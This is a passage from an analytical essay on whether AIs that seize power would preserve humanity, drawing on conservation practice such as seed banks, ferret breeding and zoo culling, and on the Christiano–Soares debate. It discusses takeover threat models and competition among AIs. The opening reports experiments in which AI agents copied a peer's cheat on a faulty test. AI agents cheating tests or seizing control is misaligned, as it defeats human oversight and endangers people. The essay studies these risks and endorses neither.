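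These experiments measure cheating, and care might not spread in the same way. A cheat gives other agents working code for a test they couldn't otherwise pass, whereas sparing humans gives them nothing they can use. Good influence did spread to some extent. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 did so when two honest teammates had posted warnings. The effect also differed between models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the results make it hard to assume that thousands of copies would decide separately just because they run separately. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found something similar outside the laboratory, where thousands of agents shared a public wiki and the first to write set conventions for later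 ones.

Rival systems from different companies should be more independent than copies, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random choice. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same text and had similar training on human feedback. Human text and feedback are also the most likely sources of any regard for humans, so rivals might well all have it or all lack it, although these studies measured errors rather than values.

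Even if rival AIs were fully independent, there would be few of them. Suppose there are five, and humans survive if at least one cares about them. If each has a one in a thousand chance of caring, humans have a half a per cent chance of survival. If each has an even chance, which is close to Christiano's view, humans have a 97 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent under a single AI. Having one or a few deciders instead of many independent ones therefore makes human survival less likely than the conservation record suggests. The reduction is enormous if AIs rarely care about humans and moderate if they are about as likely to care as not.

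Several rivals could also be worse than one. The atmosphere is hard to divide, so any one of them could overheat the Earth for everyone by covering it in factories. If all five have to refrain, and each independently has an even chance of caring enough to do so, humans have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving. An AI that cared might move some humans elsewhere before it was too late, much as biologists moved the snail darter to other rivers, but most people would presumably prefer not to depend on that.

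### Many preferences in one mind

Christiano replies that a single mind can have many largely unrelated preferences. People do, and a few of their preferences concern creatures who can offer nothing in return. If an AI's preferences are just as messy, each one is a separate chance for kindness. With ten thousand unrelated preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind, the probability that at least one is kind is 0.99995, the same as in the first calculation. About ten would be kind, and Christiano estimates that humans would need very little from them.

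As with the copies, the calculation depends on the preferences being unrelated. But one training process produces all of an AI's preferences, and if it produces one without kindness, it may produce the rest without kindness too. Soares also disputes the value of p. He thinks there are many ways to care about weak agents, and that most of them wouldn't do humans much good. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or want to improve them until they were no longer recognisable. If only one preference in a billion is kind in a way that humans would welcome, an AI with ten thousand preferences has one chance in a hundred thousand of having such a preference. Still, the exchange moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that an AI might keep humans and alter them to its taste.

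The larger difficulty is that a preference inside an AI has no resources of its own. The duke could ignore his neighbours' opinion of deer because he owned the park. The resources an AI devotes to a kind preference depend on how it combines that preference with its others.

If the AI divides its resources among its preferences in proportion to their strength, and all ten thousand are equally strong, the ten kind ones receive a thousandth of everything, which is vastly more than humans need. But the AI might instead choose the plan with the highest total score, where each preference contributes its weight multiplied by the resources it receives. Moving one unit from a preference of weight 0.001 to one of weight 0.002 then always raises the total. The best plan therefore gives everything to the heaviest preference and nothing to the others, however many of them are kind. The kind ones get something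 only if each further unit given to the heavy ones adds less to the score than the one before. This is one way an AI might come to care by amount, whereas Christiano's argument requires it to care by share.

An AI with many preferences is also likely to have some that go against humans. If one in a thousand is hostile, an AI with ten thousand preferences would have about ten hostile ones. People who love animals often eat them too, and societies spend far more on raising animals for meat than on protecting them. Nothing guarantees that an AI would act on its kind preferences, so its treatment of humans would depend on how strong those are relative to its hostile and merely greedy ones.

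Nobody knows how a superintelligence would combine its preferences. Humans seem to do something closer to bargaining than to maximising one sum, since few people give up every small pleasure for their largest project. But an AI that can rewrite itself might tidy up its preferences in a way that people can't, and the result would probably depend on its strongest ones. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to treat a single AI as a single draw with p = 0.001, but it doesn't bring the chance back up to 0.99995.

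### Whether competition would remove small concerns

If several AIs survive the takeover and compete, each builds others, and those that gather resources fastest and pass on that tendency become more common. An AI that spends resources on humans has fewer left for growth, so the argument is that AIs that care about humans become rarer over many rounds.

How far an AI falls behind its rivals by spending on humans depends on how much it spends. Suppose an AI sets aside a share s of its income for humans each round and is otherwise identical to its rivals. After T rounds, its size relative to theirs is (1 − s)^T. If s is 1 per cent, its relative size after a thousand rounds is about 0.00004. If s is a trillionth, it has lost only about a billionth of its relative size, which no competitor would notice. Christiano makes this point when he says selection barely affects very small amounts of kindness.

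But the share may not be tiny while the competition lasts. Early on, the AIs would have little besides the Earth, and leaving it habitable could mean giving up sites and energy that a rival would use at once. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists protecting frail biological humans as a possible "unique vulnerability" in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). Rivals with no humans to defend could threaten the humans that such an AI must protect.

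Lo and Zhao (2026) give this kind of argument a mathematical form in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, AI lineages spread and compete, and helping humans slows a lineage's growth. Humans who benefit may become more numerous and more able to support AIs, but that support can reach every lineage, including those that never helped and so never slowed their own growth. Selection therefore favours helping only if humans direct their support to the lineages that helped them. Copies in the same lineage share infrastructure and can all fail together, so helping works as a kind of insurance if humans choose to restore the lineages that have helped them.

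That insurance loses its value as AIs learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find a threshold of self-sufficiency beyond which selection favours not helping at all, even if humans can tell perfectly which AIs have helped. AIs that hold effectively all power on Earth would probably be past it. The model concerns help that slows a lineage's growth, so it doesn't refute Christiano's point about a trillionth.

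Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, is more hopeful about competition, arguing that it produced human values. This is a fair correction to the idea that competition eliminates everything except greed. But cooperation is most useful between parties who can help or hurt each other, so a superintelligence might cooperate well with other superintelligences while humans gained nothing from it.

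An AI's small concern for humans could survive competition in two main ways. One is that the AIs coordinate. Carlsmith distinguishes races that every party would rather call off from contests with agents that simply want to grow as fast as possible. Agents that want only growth have no reason to sign an agreement, but an agreement can end the other kind of race, and an AI with a slight fondness for humans could then keep it without falling behind. Some early evidence suggests that AIs cooperate readily, at least with their own kind. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) cites security incidents in which agents running on OpenAI models worked together, some of them apparently giving up their own chance of success for the group. The timing matters for humans because an agreement preserves only the concerns that the AIs still have when they make it.

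One AI could also gain a lead so secure that it no longer needs to save resources to compete. Competition would then not force it to give up its small concerns, but the fate of humans would again depend on a single agent's decisions.

A patient AI might also try to compete ruthlessly now and be kind later. This strategy works well for many aims. An AI that wants paperclips can compete as ruthlessly as any rival for a thousand years and make the paperclips afterwards. The strategy works badly for keeping existing humans alive, because they may die before the competition ends. The nearest equivalent would be to store people's cells or brain scans and revive the people afterwards, much as frozen zoos store animal cells so that species might be restored later.

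### Law among AIs

Having several AIs would help humans most if each respected what the others held, because then one AI that wanted to keep humans alive would be enough. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* considers what makes such boundaries hold. Clippy is the stock example of a misaligned AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a group of people who love paperclips but scrupulously obey the law. They work hard, grow rich by honest trade and eventually own most of the universe, which they fill with paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure and very large backyard. He would consider this a terrible waste of galaxies, but it is very different from everyone else being murdered for their atoms.

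Carlsmith's paperclip lovers leave their neighbours alone although they want different things, but he doesn't claim that AIs would be like them. In the scenario that worries Yudkowsky, as Carlsmith describes it, only power and ethics can make a boundary hold, and the AIs have all the power and no ethics. Carlsmith notes that many of the practical benefits of respecting boundaries come from avoiding conflict between agents of roughly comparable strength, though he expects that AIs and humans may be comparable enough for this during parts of the transition.

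David Hume reached a similar view in the eighteenth century. In *Of Justice*, he imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to resist them. He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures could have no property. The "only check" on humans would be their own "compassion and kindness". He thought animals were plainly in this situation.

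In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that humans could live comfortably on what they own in a world of far more capable robots, if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans. He compares humans in that world to retirees choosing a country, who have few skills to sell and so mainly need the locals to respect their savings.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, AI researcher Katja Grace explains why AIs might uphold laws that protect humans. Where no agent is stronger than all the rest combined, law amounts to a promise by a large group to side with anyone whom others try to rob. Breaking the promise is risky, because a conspirator has to recruit a majority before somebody reports the plot. It also sets a precedent that gives each member of that majority more reason to fear being in the next minority to be robbed. This arrangement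 could protect humans even if they had no strength of their own and the AIs didn't like them.

As Grace says, the argument is weak if there is an obvious line between humans and AIs. If every AI can see that humans are a separate case, robbing them threatens nobody else. Guive Assadi accepts a similar condition in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that property rights would restrain even a paperclip maker that couldn't win a revolution alone, but only while the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule. One such rule would give property only to agents with superhuman powers of coordination.

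Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to find such a rule easily. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief among other farmers. They add that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, and so wouldn't need to treat humans fairly to show they can be trusted.

Hens are a better guide here than condors, because their situation is closer to how law among the strong usually treats those outside it. Human property law has been stable for centuries in many places without giving hens ownership of their eggs. Where the law does protect animals, people wrote it because they cared about the animals or wanted something from them. Grace's remedy is to have many kinds of AI and many mixtures of human and machine live under the same law, so that there is no obvious place to draw a line that leaves people unprotected. Humans would have to arrange that before a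 takeover, and the AIs would have to find it too troublesome to draw such a line afterwards.

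## How much of conservation serves human uses and tastes

People conserve some species because they are useful, whether for crops, medicines, research, income from tourists, or services such as pollination and clean water. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today for a similar reason, because people eat them and their eggs, though nobody calls that conservation. People also preserve animals they find beautiful, large or somewhat like us. And they may simply want a species to exist. Economists call this existence value and measure it as what people would pay for a species to go on existing even if they never use or see it.

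A superintelligence doesn't need food and may not share human tastes, so the argument from conservation depends on existence value, the value people place on a species' survival apart from any use they make of it. Existence value slightly overstates the disinterested concern that would help humans, because someone who will never see a panda may still pay to preserve pandas for being cute. The relevant measure is therefore how much people do for species that they neither use nor especially like.

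### What the collections are for

Seed banks are mostly for use. One example is the first withdrawal from the Svalbard vault, made by the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), which breeds crops for dry regions and kept its main genebank in Aleppo, Syria. Between 2008 and 2014 it sent 116,484 seed samples to Svalbard, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). ICARDA says this was about 80 per cent of its Syrian collection. The war escalated in 2012, and by 2015 the genebank could no longer do its work.

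ICARDA took seeds back from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic in 2015, 2017 and 2019. In the last shipment, 31 boxes of wheat and barley seeds went to Morocco, and five boxes of seeds for clover, peas, grasses and other fodder plants went to Lebanon. Staff in both countries planted the returned seeds and harvested new ones for researchers and breeders. According to the vault, they had also deposited fresh seed of 42,729 samples there by 2019.

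When ICARDA first withdrew seeds from the Arctic vault, its cold store in Aleppo was still running. Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow* explains that staff couldn't use the surrounding land to grow fresh seed, and that ICARDA normally sends out about 25,000 samples a year. So the institute wanted the seeds back largely to distribute them again, since it could have left them in the Arctic if it had only wanted the varieties to survive.

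Frozen zoos are harder to classify. The San Diego collection mostly served research, a human use, but Benirschke began it with no definite use in mind. *Evolving conservation*, a review of newer methods, recommends banking reproductive cells and tissues from wild animals so that keepers can later add genetic variety to captive populations. That purpose is closer to existence value, though people still have to choose which animals' cells to freeze.

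Captive breeding has mixed motives too, since zoos live partly on ticket sales. *Evaluating the Contribution of North American Zoos and Aquariums* reports that these institutions spent $28.9 million from 2013 to 2015 on field conservation and research for 74 species on the American endangered list. Most of it went to assurance populations, groups kept in case a species goes extinct in the wild. Birds and mammals received the most, and they are also what most visitors come to see. A zoo trying to save as many species as possible per dollar would probably keep more snails, but this doesn't prove that keepers choose animals to please visitors.

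### Whether usefulness protects a cheap collection

Recent events in the United States partly test whether people reliably keep a collection that is both cheap and useful. The National Plant Germplasm System, the federal network of genebanks, holds 600,000 genetic lines of some 200 crops, according to Public News Service (2025). In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 30 of the system's employees, a tenth of the staff, in a mass firing of recent hires. They included Neha Kothari, whom the Department of Agriculture had hired four months earlier to run the collections more efficiently. Science's *U.S. gene banks, key to new crops, hobbled by Trump job cuts* (2025) adds that the government froze or cancelled ten vacancies, and that about ten more people accepted an offer to resign.

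After academics and the farm industry complained, USDA reinstated Kothari. A court temporarily reinstated others, but many had still not returned when *Ohio Crops at Risk as Federal Cuts Disrupt Seed Preservation* warned that the year's regeneration was in danger. Regeneration means growing stored seeds into plants to get new seeds. Genebanks have to keep doing it because even frozen seeds slowly lose the ability to sprout.

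USDA then decided to close its research campus at Beltsville, Maryland, saying that repairs would cost $500 million immediately and $40 million a year after that. Guarino (2026), in *The NPGS after Beltsville*, notes that the seed collections are elsewhere and that the plan includes a new distribution centre in Iowa. He worries more about the Beltsville team that coordinates the genebanks, because the announcement left its future unclear. In July 2026 scientific societies asked Congress to examine plans to move several collections, including the national soybean collection (Martin, *Congress Urged to Review USDA Collection Relocation*, 2026). In October a federal judge found the reorganisation probably illegal and halted it until at least 11 December (SEJ, *USDA Scientists Get Reprieve From Lab Closures, But For How Long?*, 2026). In November a judge refused to lift that order (Heckman, *USDA’s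 request to lift stay on employee relocations denied by federal judge*, 2026).

The people defending the genebanks mostly talked about how useful they are. ASA, CSSA, and SSSA, the American societies for agronomy, crop science and soil science, stressed the millions of dollars that genebanks return to farmers and consumers each year. USDA evidently agrees that crop genes are valuable, because it put $180 million into studying them while tightening its budget (Daily, 2026, *USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative*).

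The collections have survived so far, but officials damaged the system, apparently without deciding anything about seeds. They didn't pay attention even though the collections were very useful and cost little. It would be wrong to assume that a superintelligence would be careless in the same way, since it would hardly forget that humans existed.

A superintelligence would also have much less use for humans than breeders have for wheat. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would only slow a superintelligence down, much as a human partner now makes a chess program play worse. Breeders do keep seeds whose use they can't yet predict, and an AI might keep humans for the same reason. But breeders need a living seed to grow a plant, while a detailed record of humans might be enough for a superintelligence.

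### Which species get the money

In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman studied which traits of a species attract government protection and money. They found that "visceral" traits, such as a species' size and whether people consider it a higher form of life, mattered much more than "scientific" ones, such as how endangered it is and how few close relatives it has. An earlier version, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, reported that the American government even spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk. Its examples of popular animals in relatively little danger include the bald eagle and the grizzly bear.

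Metrick and Weitzman looked only at vertebrates. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, repeated their analysis with spending from 1993 to 2016 and added plants and invertebrates, which raised the number of species from 511 to more than 64,500. They first modelled which species the government lists. Danger strongly affects this decision, and a species one step below the most endangered category has about a quarter of the odds of being listed as one in that category. But an invertebrate has less than a tenth of the odds of an equally endangered mammal, and a plant has about two-fifths.

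They then modelled spending on the Fish and Wildlife Service's listed species, excluding salmon and other species under the fisheries agency. From this they estimated the direct cost of managing one species for a century after listing, discounting later spending to present value.

| Group | Spending per listed species over 100 years, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Birds | 107.6 |
| Mammals | 74.1 |
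| Reptiles | 61.1 |
| Fish | 57.9 |
| Amphibians | 39.5 |
| Invertebrates | 8.4 |
| Plants | 3.5 |

The differences among vertebrates were not statistically significant once the model controlled for other traits, so the preference seems to be for animals with backbones rather than for cuddly ones. Unlike Metrick and Weitzman, Moore and colleagues found that spending rises with a species' risk of extinction, by around 15 per cent for each step on a three-point scale. That is a sign of disinterested concern, but the effect is small compared with the difference in spending between a toad and a cactus.

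Spending is an imperfect measure of concern, because some species are expensive to save. About half of US spending on endangered species goes to salmon and steelhead trout on the West Coast (Brown and Flesher, 2024, *America spends $1.2 billion a year on endangered species*). These fish range widely and have to get past enormous dams. Commercial fishers and Native American tribes also want them back, so human use explains a good part of the spending.

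Expense can't explain why the species at the bottom of the list get so little, though. In 2020 agencies spent $100 on the Virginia fringed mountain snail and nothing on more than 200 other species. Leah Gerber, a conservation scientist at Arizona State University, told Brown and Flesher that a tiny fraction of the spotted owl's budget could save whole species of cacti. These cases count against the second step of the argument from conservation, that humans preserve species when doing so is cheap, because humans often don't preserve species even when it would be cheap.

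Benoit Guénard and his team examined nearly 15,000 conservation projects spanning 25 years. They found that almost 94 per cent of threatened species received no support, while nearly a third of the money went to species that weren't threatened, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary, *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025). Seven species of sea turtle received 87 per cent of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are at risk. The European Union's LIFE programme spent 468 times more per known species on vertebrates than on invertebrates, according to *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*.

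### What people say they would pay

Government budgets might understate how much people care about protecting species, so economists also survey people. In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes a plan to protect a species and asks how much a household would pay for it. In a choice experiment, people choose between plans with different results and prices.

Moore and colleagues collected 48 such estimates for 36 listed species and multiplied each by the number of households in the area surveyed. For most species, the total was ten to a hundred times what the government spent directly. Salmon were the main exception. If these answers are even roughly right, the public values endangered species at far more than it gets its governments to spend on them.

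Economists have argued for some thirty years about whether surveys that ask people what they would pay for conservation mean anything. Respondents never have to pay the amounts they name. Their answers can also depend very little on how much good the money would do. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics concluded that people were offering to pay for the feeling of having helped. An AI that was just as insensitive to numbers might set aside as much for two thousand humans as for all of us.

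People can also become unwilling to pay for conservation when they see specifically what they would have to give up. One survey of people living near the Steller sea lion's range linked the animal's recovery to closing local fishing grounds, and the average value they placed on the animal was negative.

Much of what these surveys measure is appeal. According to Mongabay's *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first* (2008), Berta Martin combined 60 surveys and found that attractiveness mattered most, and that the size of an animal's eyes was the best predictor. Usefulness for hunting or tourism came next, and scientific considerations such as the level of threat came last. Researchers also tend to ask about animals that people already like. The 36 species in Moore and colleagues' collection include one plant, three invertebrates and no amphibians.

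Martin found that scientific considerations mattered more to better-informed people. A superintelligence would be extremely well informed, but information can only redirect concern that already exists.

### Pandas, earwigs and screwworm flies

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI somehow acquires a humanlike drive to preserve the world it came from. They note that people rally to save pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and that many people would gladly be rid of malaria mosquitoes. The human drive to preserve is mixed up with everything else humans want, they argue, so an AI's would be mixed up with whatever the AI wants.

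Screwworm fly larvae eat living animals from the inside. Rather than preserve these flies as they are, people with enough technology might alter them to anaesthetise their victims or to lay their eggs in plants. An AI that found some human states of mind as repellent as we find screwworms might likewise keep a version of humanity with loneliness or music removed.

People have gone further than editing the screwworm. For decades, factories have bred the flies by the million, sterilised them with radiation and released them so that wild females mate with them and lay eggs that never hatch. This captive breeding is meant to exterminate the fly, at least locally. The fly has now returned to Texas, and Farm Policy News notes that the agency fighting it had recently lost 23 per cent of its staff.

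Rescue has somewhat altered even species that people love. Some of the ranchers who saved the bison crossed them with cattle, and many bison still carry cattle genes. When keepers brought in the last condors, they treated them for parasites. The treatment may have wiped out a louse that lived only on condors and that nobody regarded as part of what they were trying to save.

The frog is a weaker example than the earwig because its looks had little to do with people's failure to save it. Both species of gastric-brooding frog disappeared by the mid-1980s, probably because of a fungal disease that nobody had yet identified. Scientists were fascinated by how the mothers raised their young in their stomachs, and Australian researchers later tried to clone the frog from frozen tissue.

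People also protect many species that are neither charming nor profitable. Zoos have bred small tree snails from Polynesia since the 1980s and returned thousands of them to their islands. More than 900 American plants have legal protection, many of them known to few people besides botanists. The selectivity argument therefore shows only that an AI's concern might miss humans or distort them.

Humans might also stand out to an AI in a way that earwigs don't stand out to us, because a language model learns from text that people wrote, mostly about people. If an AI had any tendency to preserve things, humans would be an obvious candidate. But a species can get attention without getting much care. Moore and colleagues counted how often the names of species appear in English-language books, and found that the frequency of mentions had no effect on listing and only a very small effect on spending.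 This is loose evidence about AIs, because training on text shapes an AI much more than books shape a wildlife agency.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the related hope that an AI would find humans interesting in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* They think an AI that wanted fascinating minds could build better ones out of the same matter. If it valued humans as part of its history, it might store their brains, or a file describing them, without keeping anyone alive. Their reply is more convincing if the AI is merely curious, since a substitute can satisfy curiosity, than if it is attached to particular people, since someone who loves an old dog doesn't want a more interesting one.

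### What is left without use and appeal

Most seed banking and much of the spending on salmon would end if people didn't conserve species for their usefulness. Zoos would keep far fewer mammals and birds, and sea turtles would lose most of their funding, if people didn't favor animals they find appealing. A small amount of conservation would remain without either motive. In 2020, the 900 or so protected American plants received about $26 million, or roughly $29,000 each, and insects received half a per cent of the total. Even these figures overstate how much conservation is disinterested, because some of the plants are pretty and some of the insects pollinate crops.

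A few determined people are also responsible for much of that remainder. The Senate's version of the Endangered Species Act left plants out. Brown and Flesher recount how Lee Talbot, a White House scientist, and botanists from the Smithsonian Institution got them put back in at the last minute.

Most conservation effort comes from motives that a superintelligence may not have, and the rest reaches only some of the species that it could cheaply save. This makes human survival moderately less likely than the whole conservation record suggests. In humans' favour, a superintelligence on Earth would have only one human species to consider, while people divide their limited attention among tens of thousands of threatened species, many of which hardly anyone has heard of. If it cared about humans even as much as people care about an obscure snail, it would not have to divide that concern among so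 many species.

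## What it means that conserved organisms cannot object

Even the species that people care about most have no say in how people save them. A ferret can bite the biologist who traps it, but nobody treats the bite as a refusal. Conservationists can therefore do things to animals that would be atrocities if done to people, such as capturing every survivor of a population, choosing which animals mate, and killing those whose genes aren't needed. A superintelligence that wanted to preserve humans might treat us the same way unless it cared that we can refuse.

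### Capturing the last ferrets

The black-footed ferret hunts prairie dogs on the plains of North America and shelters in their burrows. By 1979 biologists thought it was extinct. In 1981 a ranch dog near Meeteetse, Wyoming, brought home a dead one, and surveys found about 120 living nearby. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *BFF 4 EVER* describes a long debate over whether to capture them immediately. Officials decided to watch the colony and prepare to breed ferrets in captivity if its numbers fell too far.

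The numbers fell in 1985, when disease was killing both the ferrets and the prairie dogs. Biologists caught six ferrets that autumn, and all six died of canine distemper. They caught six more, then eleven in 1986, and on 28 February 1987 they caught the last known wild ferret, a mature male they named Scarface. That left 18 animals to breed from. Most of the other males were very young, and an attempt at artificial insemination failed, but Scarface fathered a litter of six that spring. The next year 13 litters produced 34 kits. In 1991 biologists released 49 young ferrets on the Wyoming prairie.

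Seven of the 24 ferrets that people took from the wild passed their genes on to the later population, according to *Using hair cortisol analysis to understand the biological factors*. Those seven led to well over 11,000 kits, according to *Evolving conservation*, and about 650 ferrets are alive today. *Markers of fertility in reproductive microbiomes* puts the number in the wild at 300 to 500 and adds that nearly every wild population has needed repeated releases. The US government missed the best time of year to release captive ferrets when it shut down in October 2025, according to the Endangered Species Coalition's *The Black-Footed Ferret, America’s Most Endangered Mammal, on the Brink*.

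The condor also still depends on its keepers. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026) counts 607 birds, 392 of them wild. In 2025, 16 chicks fledged in the wild and 22 wild birds died, so the wild population would have shrunk if keepers hadn't released 46 captive-bred birds. Lead poisoning, mostly from bullet fragments in the carcasses they eat, accounts for half of the wild condor deaths since 1992 whose cause is known.

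Both species would probably be gone if the animals had been able to refuse capture. Some environmentalists argued in the 1980s that the last condors should stay free even if that meant extinction, and the National Audubon Society sued to stop the government from catching them but lost on appeal in 1986. Nobody could ask the condors, so people who all claimed to speak for them argued the case in court. An AI could conceivably be able to save humans only by means that most humans rejected, but a superintelligence would presumably have better options than the biologists who trapped the condors.

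### Choosing who breeds

Keepers choose ferret pairs from a studbook, which records the pedigree of every animal in the programme. They start from the kinship between two animals. At any given place in the genome, take one copy of the gene at random from each animal. Their kinship f is the chance that both copies descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is zero for unrelated animals and a quarter for full siblings whose parents are unrelated. The mean kinship of animal i is its average kinship with all N animals in the population, itself included:

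mk(i) = [f(i,1) + f(i,2) + … + f(i,N)] / N.

Mean kinship is high for an animal with many living relatives and low for one from a rare family line. Keepers can even out the founders' shares of the gene pool by mating animals with low mean kinship or removing the offspring of those with high mean kinship. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations* lists culling as one way of removing these offspring.

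Arguelles, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Reproductive endocrinology of endangered black-footed ferrets*, describe how the Toronto Zoo breeds the ferrets. Adults of this solitary species live alone indoors and meet another ferret only when staff introduce a pair. Staff examine a female's vaginal cells to see whether she is ready to mate and check her for sperm afterwards. The paper cites an earlier study in which 55 to 58 per cent of males in their prime failed to sire a litter each season. About a third of these failures were due to behaviour, such as males positioning themselves wrongly. Others were physical and may result from inbreeding.

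Hormones in the droppings of ferrets that failed to breed gave no sign of chronic stress, so this life may be much less unpleasant for a ferret than it would be for a person. But Arguelles and colleagues suggest that testosterone supplements might help males that don't mate. Keepers in a breeding programme can treat an animal's reluctance as a technical problem and try to solve it by changing the animal.

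The breeding programme uses some ferrets that have died. Keepers have produced about 140 kits by artificial insemination, a few of them with sperm frozen for 10 to 20 years. In 2020, scientists cloned Willa, a dead female whose tissue samples contain three times as much unique genetic variation as the average living ferret, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024). She now has three clones. One of them, Antonia, raised two kits in 2024, and Revive & Restore, a non-profit group that worked on the cloning, reports four more litters from the clones and their offspring in 2025. The cloning gave the programme an eighth founder, but it did not benefit Willa unless a ferret can benefit from having descendants 36 years after its death.

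### Killing healthy animals

In February 2014 the Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy 18-month-old giraffe. Staff shot him with a bolt gun, dissected him in front of a crowd that included children, and fed the meat to the lions. According to Smith (2014), in *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage*, the zoo killed Marius because the European breeding programme already had plenty of giraffes with similar genes, so he was no use for breeding. The zoo's scientific director, Bengt Holst, also rejected castration because a giraffe with rarer genes could make better use of the space.

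More than 27,000 people signed a petition asking the zoo to wait until someone found Marius another home, and wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands offered to keep him at their own expense. The zoo turned them down and killed him as part of its work to preserve giraffes. It was looking after a population, and Marius's interest in staying alive counted for very little.

In July 2025 the Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 Guinea baboons from a group of 43 in an enclosure meant for 25. It had tried for years to avoid this, according to Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management*. Only two other zoos had taken any baboons since 2011, 16 in all. Contraceptives that were supposed to be temporary had left females permanently infertile. The zoo refused to sterilise the whole group because it would then die out, and European zoos want a reserve population in case the species disappears in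 the wild. Staff and outside scientists drew up a decision tree for each animal based on its age, sex, fitness and whether it was pregnant or nursing. Animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint, as Shelton (2025) reports in *Outcry in Germany as zoo kills 12 baboons*.

The zoo says it lets its baboons breed partly for their own welfare, since choosing partners, mating and raising young are central to a baboon's social life. The University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos* summarises a policy statement in which some researchers urge zoos to let animals reproduce and then cull the surplus. They argue that contraception produces ageing populations and stops adults from fulfilling one of their most basic drives.

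These keepers consider what their animals want, and they may well be right that baboons like having babies. But they satisfy the wish to breed and override the wish to live, and no baboon can tell them it would rather live than breed. An AI that cared about people in this way could let us have a rich family life and kill a quarter of us whenever we outgrew the space it had set aside for us.

### How few people would be enough

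Population genetics gives a rough idea of how many humans a species-level rescue would need. Frankham (2005), in *Genetics and extinction*, gives the standard equation for how a closed population that mates at random loses genetic diversity:

H(t)/H(0) = (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t.

The left side is the share of the original diversity that remains after t generations. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the actual number of animals, because some leave many offspring and others none.

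Zoos commonly aim to keep 90 per cent of a population's genetic diversity for a century or two. Two centuries is about eight human generations of 25 years. Setting the left side to 0.9 and t to 8 gives an effective population size, Ne, of about 38. Even if the effective size were a tenth of the actual one, fewer than 400 people would be enough, or about one in 20 million of those now alive. With frozen sperm and eggs, the AI could manage with fewer.

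The figure of 400 is a minimum. Conservationists usually want more, such as thousands of wild ferrets, but they don't have enough money or prairie. A superintelligence might not face these shortages, in which case it would not need to stop at 400. But even a well-meaning zoo has limited space, and the goal of preserving the human species does not require the rest of us.

### Whether a caring AI would ask

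Christiano defines kindness as helping existing weaker agents get what they want, which rules out most of this. He and Soares argued in the comments on one of Soares's essays about whether an AI with a little of this kindness would help people in a way they could accept.

Christiano imagines humans meeting a weaker species that is very alien but can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as ours. The humans care slightly about these creatures and have no reason to kill them. He thinks most people would consult the creatures, see that they didn't want to die and let them live. He also thinks people would try something else if the creatures hated the help they were offered. He allows that some utilitarians might impose a plan that the beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but he thinks this is unusual and that ordinary attempts to respect someone's preferences involve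 ideas like autonomy and self-determination.

A ferret's keepers can't explain a breeding programme to it, even if they want to, so their treatment of ferrets is poor evidence of how they would treat an animal that could answer.

Soares replies that most ways of caring about weak agents would do them little good. He worries less about help that people reject outright than about a series of changes that they approve one at a time, but that leads somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He says that teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

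He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expects that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could set the fish on a path to learning about friendship too.

Other participants offered two good answers to this. One was that a helper afraid of ruining the aliens can leave them alone. The other was that the wish not to die is so simple and widespread that almost any method of working out what humans want should pick it up. But both answers are about survival, and Soares was mostly asking whether humans would get a future they would endorse.

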